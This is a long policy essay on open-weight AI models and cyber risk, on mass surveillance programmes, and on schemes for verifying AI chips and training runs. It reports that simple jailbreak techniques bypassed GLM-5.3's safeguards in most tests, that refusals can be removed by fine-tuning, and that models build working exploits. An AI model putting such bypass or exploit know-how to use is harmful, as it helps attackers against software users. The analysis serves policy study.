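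Z.ai first shared the model only with selected security partners and held back the weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. After a short delay, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

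Eleven days is long enough to warn a few partners about the worst flaws but far too short for everyone to install the fixes. Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed the fix two months after it became available. Z.ai's systems for screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work don't cover downloaded copies.

### The distillation charge

American officials attribute much of the Chinese laboratories' speed to distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use by customers to build competing products.

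In talks that July, before the three agencies made their accusation, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes one unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

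Some evidence supports the milder view. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* discusses GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks, which proves little, since a copy might do well on tests and not much else. But it also did better on ten private hacking scenarios built around real flaws, one of which allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. A mere copy should not outdo the original on problems like these. However, ten scenarios are a small sample, and distillation may still have given Z.ai a good start.

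Release schedules may also explain some of the gap, because every estimate counts from a model's release date. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories release models on a faster cycle, so they can look closer to the frontier than they are if American companies hold finished models back for longer. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could slow the spread by blocking suspicious customers, but they can do little about a rival that trains its own models well and publishes them promptly.

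### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a method or program that takes advantage of it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 about a month after its weights were released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits without human help.

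Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

The finding about exploits seems to me much more important than the one about safeguards, because even if none of the tricks had worked, somebody with the weights could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but others found much the same. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open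 model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

It is less clear that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues nonetheless write as though models of Mythos Preview's class have now spread.

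### Flaws, attacks and damage

The number of software flaws that AI models find is a poor guide to the damage, because a flaw does no harm until somebody uses it in a real attack. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that people can find many of the same flaws without these models.

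In October 2026, security teams faced so many critical flaws that people started calling the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. It is unclear how much of the surge came from open models and how much from closed ones. A surge in disclosures is also not necessarily bad news, because successful defenders would find and disclose more flaws too.

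Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix and see where the flaw is before users receive the update. One of the exploits let a web page copy files from a visitor's computer without any further click. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But Anthropic's security researchers say that much real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that remain unfixed on some devices. Cheap exploits give defenders less time to install the fixes.

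Evidence of actual attacks is much thinner. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get GLM-5.2 to ignore its safeguards. These discussions show interest, but they aren't evidence that the hackers have broken into anything. The clearest case of a real intrusion involved closed models. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

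The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals at the end of October after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert gives the suspected theft little weight because thieves regularly robbed cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

| Event | What happened | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's search of 269 projects | 2,436 flaws found | GLM-5.3 (open) |
| Project Glasswing | Over 10,000 flaws found | Mythos Preview (closed) |
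| PHP2Shell and GitLab | Critical flaws disclosed | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's Firefox tests | Working exploits, no victims | GLM-5.3 (open) |
| Hugging Face breach | Real intrusion | OpenAI's models (closed) |
| Binance theft | Possibly billions stolen | Unclear, perhaps none |

None of these cases connects an open model to a victim's losses. That is partly to be expected even if criminals were using open models heavily, because OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, while Z.ai can't see what people do with copies of GLM-5.3. The public record will therefore tend to make closed models look worse than open ones.

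### Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before the October flaws, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought cyberattacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. More than a month after its release, he saw little sign that much had changed. He contrasted this with warnings such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

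At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" understates how expensive and turbulent this period is, since the whole industry has to change how it handles software. He thinks it would not take much for the situation to go from technology companies working extra hard on security to public infrastructure going down, but he says that so far the chaos has affected only those who run large digital products. The specialists who respond to hacking incidents are reportedly overstretched, which he takes as a sign that the system is working.

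I think Lambert is right that the most alarming predictions have done badly so far, but his comparison with April doesn't quite work. GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos Preview, and it came out after defenders had used Mythos Preview for more than four months to find and fix flaws. A leak in April would have given them no head start. The calm after GLM-5.3's release therefore supports staggered release at least as much as openness.

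### Saxe's case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) goes further than Lambert and argues that restricting access makes people less safe. He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers, have many more chips, and control the software, so they can use AI to check it before anyone else sees it. Skilled attackers can already get into any organization they like, so he thinks better tools help them less. He notes that AI able to write convincing fraudulent messages has been available for years without transforming crime.

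Saxe wants companies to offer their best hacking models widely as closed services, with monitoring for abuse. He also wants American laboratories to release stronger open models, though he accepts that some attackers would use them. He thinks it would be more dangerous for companies in democratic countries to come to rely on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. Above all, he wants defenders to use AI for dull, neglected jobs, such as updating old software and removing access that employees no longer need.

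Saxe's point about skilled attackers can also be used against his argument. If experts can break in anywhere, organizations are safe mainly because experts are scarce and most of them don't want to attack. A model that let unskilled people do the same work would remove that protection, including against the small groups without experts that Suleyman worries about. Criminals can also adopt new tools faster than a hospital can. Saxe would probably agree that this matters, since he says the outcome depends on who adopts AI and how fast, but he is more confident that defenders will adopt it quickly.

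He also points out that the crisis supporters of restriction led people to expect has not arrived. He wrote this on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the October flaws. Part of his evidence is threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, yet he argues in the same post that attackers will avoid closed models because companies monitor them. If so, reports based on that monitoring will miss many of the attackers who matter most. The reports still have some value, because Google and Microsoft can also see attacks on their own customers.

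### Why a quiet record proves little

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known mass-casualty attack carried out with the help of AI. This is strong evidence against the view that disaster was almost certain within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but much weaker evidence about whether such attacks are rare or very rare.

Suppose one person thinks that open models as strong as GLM-5.3 create a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1%. The weights have been public for 102 days. The first person would have put the chance of no catastrophe in that time at about 97.1%, and the second at about 99.7%. Someone who first thought the two were equally likely to be right should now give the first person a 49.3% chance of being right, down from 50%. At that rate, it would take decades without a catastrophe to settle which estimate is right.

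The earlier years add little evidence. Suleyman thought the open models of 2023 were harmless, and novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little from AI, so he too would have expected those years to be quiet. Attacks also take time to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for years, and a group that downloaded GLM-5.3 in August to help it make a pathogen could still be buying equipment.

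Ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, happens constantly, so if open models are making it much worse, investigators should see more break-ins and larger losses within a year or two. That evidence will begin to show whether Lambert's forecast is right. But losses from common attacks may reveal little about the risk of extreme ones. A fall in credit card fraud, for example, would not show that nobody was planning to shut down a power grid or release a virus.

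In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined for the Belfer Center how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major terrorist attack. They ended with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible might occur. Recording predictions beforehand is one way to learn more from a rare event, because it makes it harder for anyone, including Casper and his co-authors, to claim afterwards that they had expected the attack to happen as it did. But nobody can check the predictions until there has been such an attack, so they can't show in advance whether one is coming.

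## What working surveillance systems achieve and cost

Governments and companies already monitor millions of people to catch a few, though nobody has built Bostrom's panopticon. Two older American systems, one for phone records and one for bank reports, have run long enough to be evaluated. They helped investigators learn more about existing suspects but seldom identified dangerous people who weren't already under suspicion. AI could make such systems much more effective, which would also make them easier to abuse.

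### Phone records

From 2001 to 2015, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Each record listed the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what was said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then trace contacts up to three steps from that number: its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If each number has 100 contacts, three steps can reach a million numbers.

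After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, examined it. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) reports that the NSA had only a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab to show for billions of dollars.

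Seven years without a success is weaker evidence against the programme than it sounds, because attacks are rare. A programme that stopped one attack a decade on average would have about a 50% chance of stopping none in seven years. The board had better evidence in how analysts used the records. They mostly found extra leads on known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, or confirmed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two of the board's five members disagreed with the majority's view that the programme was illegal and should end.

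The board saw no sign that officials had deliberately abused the records. It objected to the government having them at all, because a list of someone's calls can reveal a great deal about their private life, and a journalist's source may stop calling if the state keeps a record of the calls.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each search and could follow contacts only two steps from the target. Even so, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that the NSA had collected 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers under 14 orders in 2018, or about 1.4 million numbers per order. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that 15 intelligence reports cited the programme's records between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave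 the FBI anything it didn't already have. One of the two led the FBI to check somebody and take no action, and the programme produced one significant investigation in all.

### Why most alarms are false

The NSA's analysts at least started from a suspect. A system meant to find attackers whom nobody suspects has to start from everybody, and then simple arithmetic works against it. Suppose a share *p* of people are dangerous, and a system flags a share *s* of the dangerous people and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

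*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Take a very good system that flags 99% of dangerous people, and compare three ways to use it:

| People screened | Dangerous people among them | Harmless people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 1% | about 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.01% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
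| 100,000 | 10 | 1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |

In the first row, if each alarm takes ten hours to check, the police need more than 5,000 full-time investigators for a year to find 99 people. The second row shows what a hundredfold cut in errors would achieve. AI might achieve part of that cut by taking a second, closer look at everyone the first check flags. But the second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, a chemistry teacher with odd shopping habits may look suspicious both times.

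The 99% figure is also generous. So few people have attempted a mass-casualty attack that nobody has enough examples to train such a system or test whether it works.

In the third row, the worse system does as well as the system in the second row because it screens only 100,000 people with access to something dangerous, such as a certain kind of laboratory. Screening a smaller group is therefore an alternative to better technology, if access to the dangerous thing really is limited. The treatment of people wrongly flagged also matters. A thousand phone calls from a DNA supplier asking what an order is for would annoy some scientists but not cause the scandal that a thousand police raids would.

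### Bank reports

Money laundering is far more common than terrorism, so surveillance of bank customers ought to work better than surveillance for terrorists. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks and many other businesses must report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and any activity they find suspicious. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in a year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

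Investigators searched the data from these reports 63.9 million times that year, and the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to a report. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators checked the data in 94% of their cases. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. The reports were connected to a smaller share of the FBI's higher-stakes cases, with 15.1% of active international terrorism investigations linked to them, compared with 38.8% for complex financial crime.

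Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the system mostly helps after someone has noticed a crime, and that investigators could get the same records with a warrant. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), he estimates that reports started only about 275 of the tax agency's investigations. His figure seems to count only suspicious activity reports, and including the other kinds would raise it to about 308. It also covers only one agency, because FinCEN does not disclose how many FBI cases began with a report. His main point holds despite these limitations. But a warrant would not always be an adequate substitute, because an investigator has to know which bank to ask, and a central database can reveal an account that nobody knew about.

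Estimates suggest that the anti-money-laundering system stops very little criminal money. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite a United Nations figure of 0.2% and a European one of 1.1%, and call this performance abysmal. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the share below 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol compares about $3 billion intercepted each year with more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

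These ratios are uncertain. Pol says his findings can't be definitive because the data are so poor. The widely quoted figure of $274 billion for worldwide compliance costs in 2022 comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists. Judge and Kashyap add that a system that deterred most crime would seize very little, so low seizures could in principle be a good sign. They think law enforcement would cost more and be less effective without the current system, but that the system falls far short of what is possible.

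One small part of it works much better. When fraudsters trick a person or company into sending them money, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks foreign governments to freeze the money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million in losses to the programme. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. These cases are easier than most because someone has noticed the theft and knows where the money went. The NSA had the same advantage when it started from a suspect. This suggests that a tip from a victim or a supplier is often more useful than a search through everybody's records.

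The government holds a great deal of information about innocent people. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that police used FinCEN's main search portal to look at only about 5.4% of the cash reports from the previous decade. Reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents in 2020, mostly suspicious activity reports. More recently, the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had failed to follow several rules on protecting this data, according to FedScoop. Banks may also turn away customers who seem likely to cause trouble, so Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way trade-off between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to a bank account.

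AI companies that had to report suspicious customers would probably face similar incentives. A company can get into serious trouble for missing a terrorist, but rarely for filing a useless report. Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the growth in suspicious activity reports comes from this kind of defensive filing. If AI companies also filed defensively, the few reports that mattered could be very hard to find.

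### Facial recognition and unrest in China

These programmes mostly struggled because they collected more data than their staff could read. AI removes much of that problem, and China offers the best evidence of the effects. Police there can identify people who attended a protest by comparing faces on street cameras with a database.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese officials to buy facial-recognition AI and whether the technology then reduces unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, they found 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database built from news reports, and matched them by place and date with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. Officials bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest.

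Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because protests often die down by themselves. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, the database depends on news reports, so if officials who buy cameras also become better at suppressing reports of protests, some of the apparent fall in unrest could be due to reduced coverage.

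The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including some products for commercial customers. MIT News describes a cycle in which AI quells dissent and the spending on it makes the country more innovative. This is evidence against Caplan's expectation that repression would hold back closed regimes' technology until freer rivals overtook them.

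*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) found that China exports much more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. Their purchases coincide with a broader decline in their institutions, but surveillance AI may not have caused that decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive would probably want it anyway.

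Suleyman's account of China fits these findings. He describes the street cameras and the vast police database of faces, and reports that police in Zhongshan wanted cameras that could record sound up to 300 feet away. Like the officials in his other examples, those in the economists' data wanted to control their own citizens, not to guard against misuse of AI.

### American agencies and the Anthropic dispute

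Ball, who reported on Snowden's leaks for the *Guardian*, thinks the United States is closer to this than most Americans realize. He imagines federal agents using AI to run hundreds of fake accounts that join protesters' private chat groups, then matching the groups' members to shopping records and faces. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that all the technology for it is already in wide use and that the government could at least claim existing law permits it. Some pieces are certainly in place. Federal agencies legally buy large sets of personal data, networks of cameras track number plates, and immigration officers have a phone app that identifies people by their faces.

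His main point is that critics have usually attacked mass surveillance for not working. London is full of cameras, but hardly anyone watches the recordings. The philosopher Seth Lazar tells Ball that people still have their liberties thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". If AI can watch every recording and read every message, the NSA's poor results become a less reliable guide to how well surveillance will work in the future. The base-rate problem would still make rare attackers hard to find, but it hardly affects the search for protesters, who are numerous and gather in public. Better AI could therefore make surveillance effective at suppressing dissent long before it is effective at stopping a lone terrorist.

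In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over whether the department could use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. When Anthropic refused to agree, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

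The dispute shows that a company's refusal is a fairly weak protection. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours, and soon had to amend it to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance. The developer of an open model can't refuse at all. The dispute doesn't prove that the department was planning to spy on Americans, and a government can reasonably dislike having a supplier decide what its armed forces may do.

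The American programmes began for various reasons, including terrorism, drugs, tax evasion and immigration, but none began as a way to stop the spread of AI. Surveillance can evidently grow a great deal without that motive, so leaving AI open would not keep a country free of surveillance. A serious AI-assisted attack could still give governments a new reason to expand these systems, and much of the equipment would already be installed.

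### How AI companies watch their users

AI companies already do some of the monitoring that supporters of closed models rely on. Typically, software checks customers' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. It can block an answer or pass the conversation to an employee, who may close the account. For more sensitive uses, companies also ask customers to identify themselves. OpenAI asks some software developers for government identification before they can use certain models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for their strongest hacking tools.

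Companies also report users to the authorities. OpenAI made about 75,000 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in the same period of 2024. In August 2025 it said its reviewers might also tell the police about a user who seemed about to seriously hurt someone else.

A shooting in Canada shows how hard that decision is. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user's conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police but decided the threat was not imminent enough to justify it, so they only closed the account. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later found that the user had opened a second account, and loosened its rules for contacting the police.

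The monitoring had worked in the narrow sense that it picked out a real killer months in advance. But many people who write about violence are just angry or working on a crime novel. If a service with 500 million users wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them in a year, the police will get 50,000 false reports. OpenAI's new rules should catch more real threats, but police will also go to the homes of more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

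Monitoring also misses things. Most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial said the models' safeguards hardly hindered them. These novices were not trying to hide a crime, and someone who was could split the work across several accounts or companies.

The main privacy objection is that once a company keeps people's conversations for one purpose, others will want them for another. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones. The order had nothing to do with safety, and OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until September. People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so these logs can be far more revealing than a list of phone calls. But it is much easier to live without a chatbot than without a phone or a bank account.

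### Open models as protection for dissidents

That choice is worth less to someone who needs AI but can't safely use a company's service. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, argues this in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company has a copy of her plans, which a government could demand or a spy could steal. Her questions would stay on her own laptop if she ran an open model there instead. Closed models also generally require a card from a trustworthy bank, which shuts out billions of people, many of them under authoritarian governments.

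Gladstein says his foundation has worked with dozens of leading activists over the past year, some of whom have built tools for organizing protests more securely and for communicating when the internet is down. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. A good laptop or desktop computer can run a considerably stronger model, but many activists cannot afford one. A local model also offers no protection if the police seize the computer or an informer joins the group. Gladstein's argument is therefore strongest for people who have a good computer and mainly fear that someone will read their requests to an AI.

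It is still a serious argument, and defenders of closed models have no complete answer to it. They could point out that most dissidents don't need a frontier model. A model that can draft leaflets, translate interviews and write a simple app can already be downloaded, and nobody can take it back. Governments could restrict future models with dangerous abilities in biology or hacking without removing that protection. Activists would then face states with better AI than their own, but this would hurt them much less than a ban on all open weights.

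A model can't offer privacy only to people with good intentions. A feature that hides a protest plan from the Iranian police would also hide a pathogen recipe. A society that wants to protect the protesters this way has to accept that some dangerous uses will stay hidden too, or guard against them without reading people's requests, for example by screening DNA orders or checking what developers build.

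### Whether emergency powers end

Surveillance is much more dangerous if governments never give it up, and their record on this is mixed. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect phone records under orders that lasted 30 to 45 days each. From 2006 a secret court authorized the collection instead, renewing its permission about every 90 days. These short deadlines did little to limit the programme, which lasted 14 years and ended only after Snowden's leak. The narrower replacement ended faster. The NSA stopped using it in 2019, after technical problems and poor results, and Congress let the legal authority expire in 2020.

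Financial surveillance has mostly expanded, in what Judge and Kashyap call "a largely one-way ratchet". Banks had long resisted having to investigate their customers' backgrounds, but accepted it with little opposition after September 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports has grown about 80-fold since 1996. Inflation has also widened cash reporting without any new decision, because the Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold it set in 1972. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90%.

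Recently, however, the American government has cut some of this surveillance. In March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring American companies to report who really owns them, and it made the change permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It has also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect more information about payments across US borders, including cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. So surveillance can be reversed, but governments evidently don't always drop the least useful kind first. The ownership rule was meant to expose shell companies, which international assessors had considered a major gap in American controls, yet the government has kept the cash reports that police mostly ignore. Complaints from businesses may have influenced these cuts more than concern for privacy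 did.

China's controls during the COVID-19 pandemic are the closest precedent for surveillance against a biological threat. Phone apps gave each person a coloured code, and a red one meant quarantine. In June 2022, officials in Henan province misused the system as critics had feared, turning the codes of hundreds of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The government punished the officials, and that December it shut down the national app that tracked people's travel, after nearly three years of use.

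Withdrawing a programme also depends on somebody being able to find out whether it works. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA was collecting phone records every day. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few people to issue another report like the one on the NSA. Anyone who proposes to monitor AI users under an independent body's oversight should explain what happens when a president removes that body's members.

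## Ways to check AI development without watching everyone

Surveillance works better, and does less harm, when it covers only a small group with access to something dangerous. In AI, the obvious group is the owners of large numbers of AI chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so governments could inspect those and leave everyone else alone. This is the best technical case for a middle course between catastrophe and dystopia. But much of the equipment for such inspections exists only as a design or a laboratory prototype, and chips may not remain a useful bottleneck for long.

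*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes first excluding every computer too weak for a large training run, such as an individual's PC, and then checking the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that owners used their declared chips as reported and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones.

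### Keeping track of chips

A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and each chip has a serial number. A registry could record the first buyer and every later sale, much as governments register cars. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of chips to check whether their owners still have them. Barnett thinks this would be much easier for new chips than for those already sold, because smuggled chips leave no formal records.

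A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer. This method can distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but it can't identify the building a chip is in.

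NVIDIA, which designs most of these chips, has built a location check of this kind into optional software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It has since launched a monitoring service for data centres that can also confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. But NVIDIA describes the software as opt-in, so smugglers presumably wouldn't use it.

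The Chip Security Act, which was still before the US Congress in November 2026, would require some way of checking the location of exported chips. NVIDIA's trade association has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

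The bill would not track ordinary people. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excludes consumer hardware and avoids mandatory kill switches. But the bill's inspection rules may be too lenient. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely partly on surprise. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

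Many developers rent chips, so a registry of owners would miss them. Cloud companies could fill this gap by confirming their customers' identities and reporting anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. Very few customers rent 10,000 chips for three months, so a high threshold would produce few enough reports for officials to read them all, unlike the millions of reports that banks file.

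### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

A registry can show that a company has 50,000 chips, but not what the company does with them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out afterwards. (Chinchilla is an early DeepMind language model.) It works roughly like this:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is working on. It then records a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anybody alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains.
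2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that would have led to those weights.
5. Once both sides have confirmed that the transcript is authentic, inspectors check whether the run broke any rules, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain training data.

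Confirming a whole transcript would mean repeating the training run, which would cost as much as the original. Inspectors can instead recompute randomly chosen stretches. They start from one saved version of the weights, train on the declared data for a while, and check whether the result is close to the next saved version. If a developer had faked 1% of the stretches, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake. Inspectors might still not recognize it, because small differences between chips mean that even an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights. Baker and colleagues also list detecting deliberately misleading data and code among the unsolved problems.

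The number of chips to inspect depends mostly on the size of the run. If a randomly chosen chip has a probability *q* of holding evidence, then to find at least one such chip with probability *p*, inspectors must check

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

Suppose somebody uses 49,000 of the world's 10 million AI chips for a month on a forbidden run of just over 10²⁶ operations. About one chip in 200 would take part, and nearly all of those would save a hash. Inspectors would need to check about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, for a 90% chance of catching the run. OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 in 2020 was about 400 times smaller, and to catch one that size they would need to check 2.4 million chips a year.

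Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. One data centre in Memphis now has a twentieth of that, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The inspectorate would have to grow as well, or stop trying to catch the smaller runs.

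Shavit offered his scheme as a list of technical problems to solve, and some look difficult. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. People also use AI chips for other work, such as modelling the climate, and he knew of no simple way for a chip to detect which kind of job it was running. Until someone finds a way, some chips would have to be exempt.

### Power meters and network taps

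Inspectors who don't trust a chip's own software can attach instruments to the outside. During training, chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the model's weights, so their power use follows a repeating pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Their software could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not encountered.

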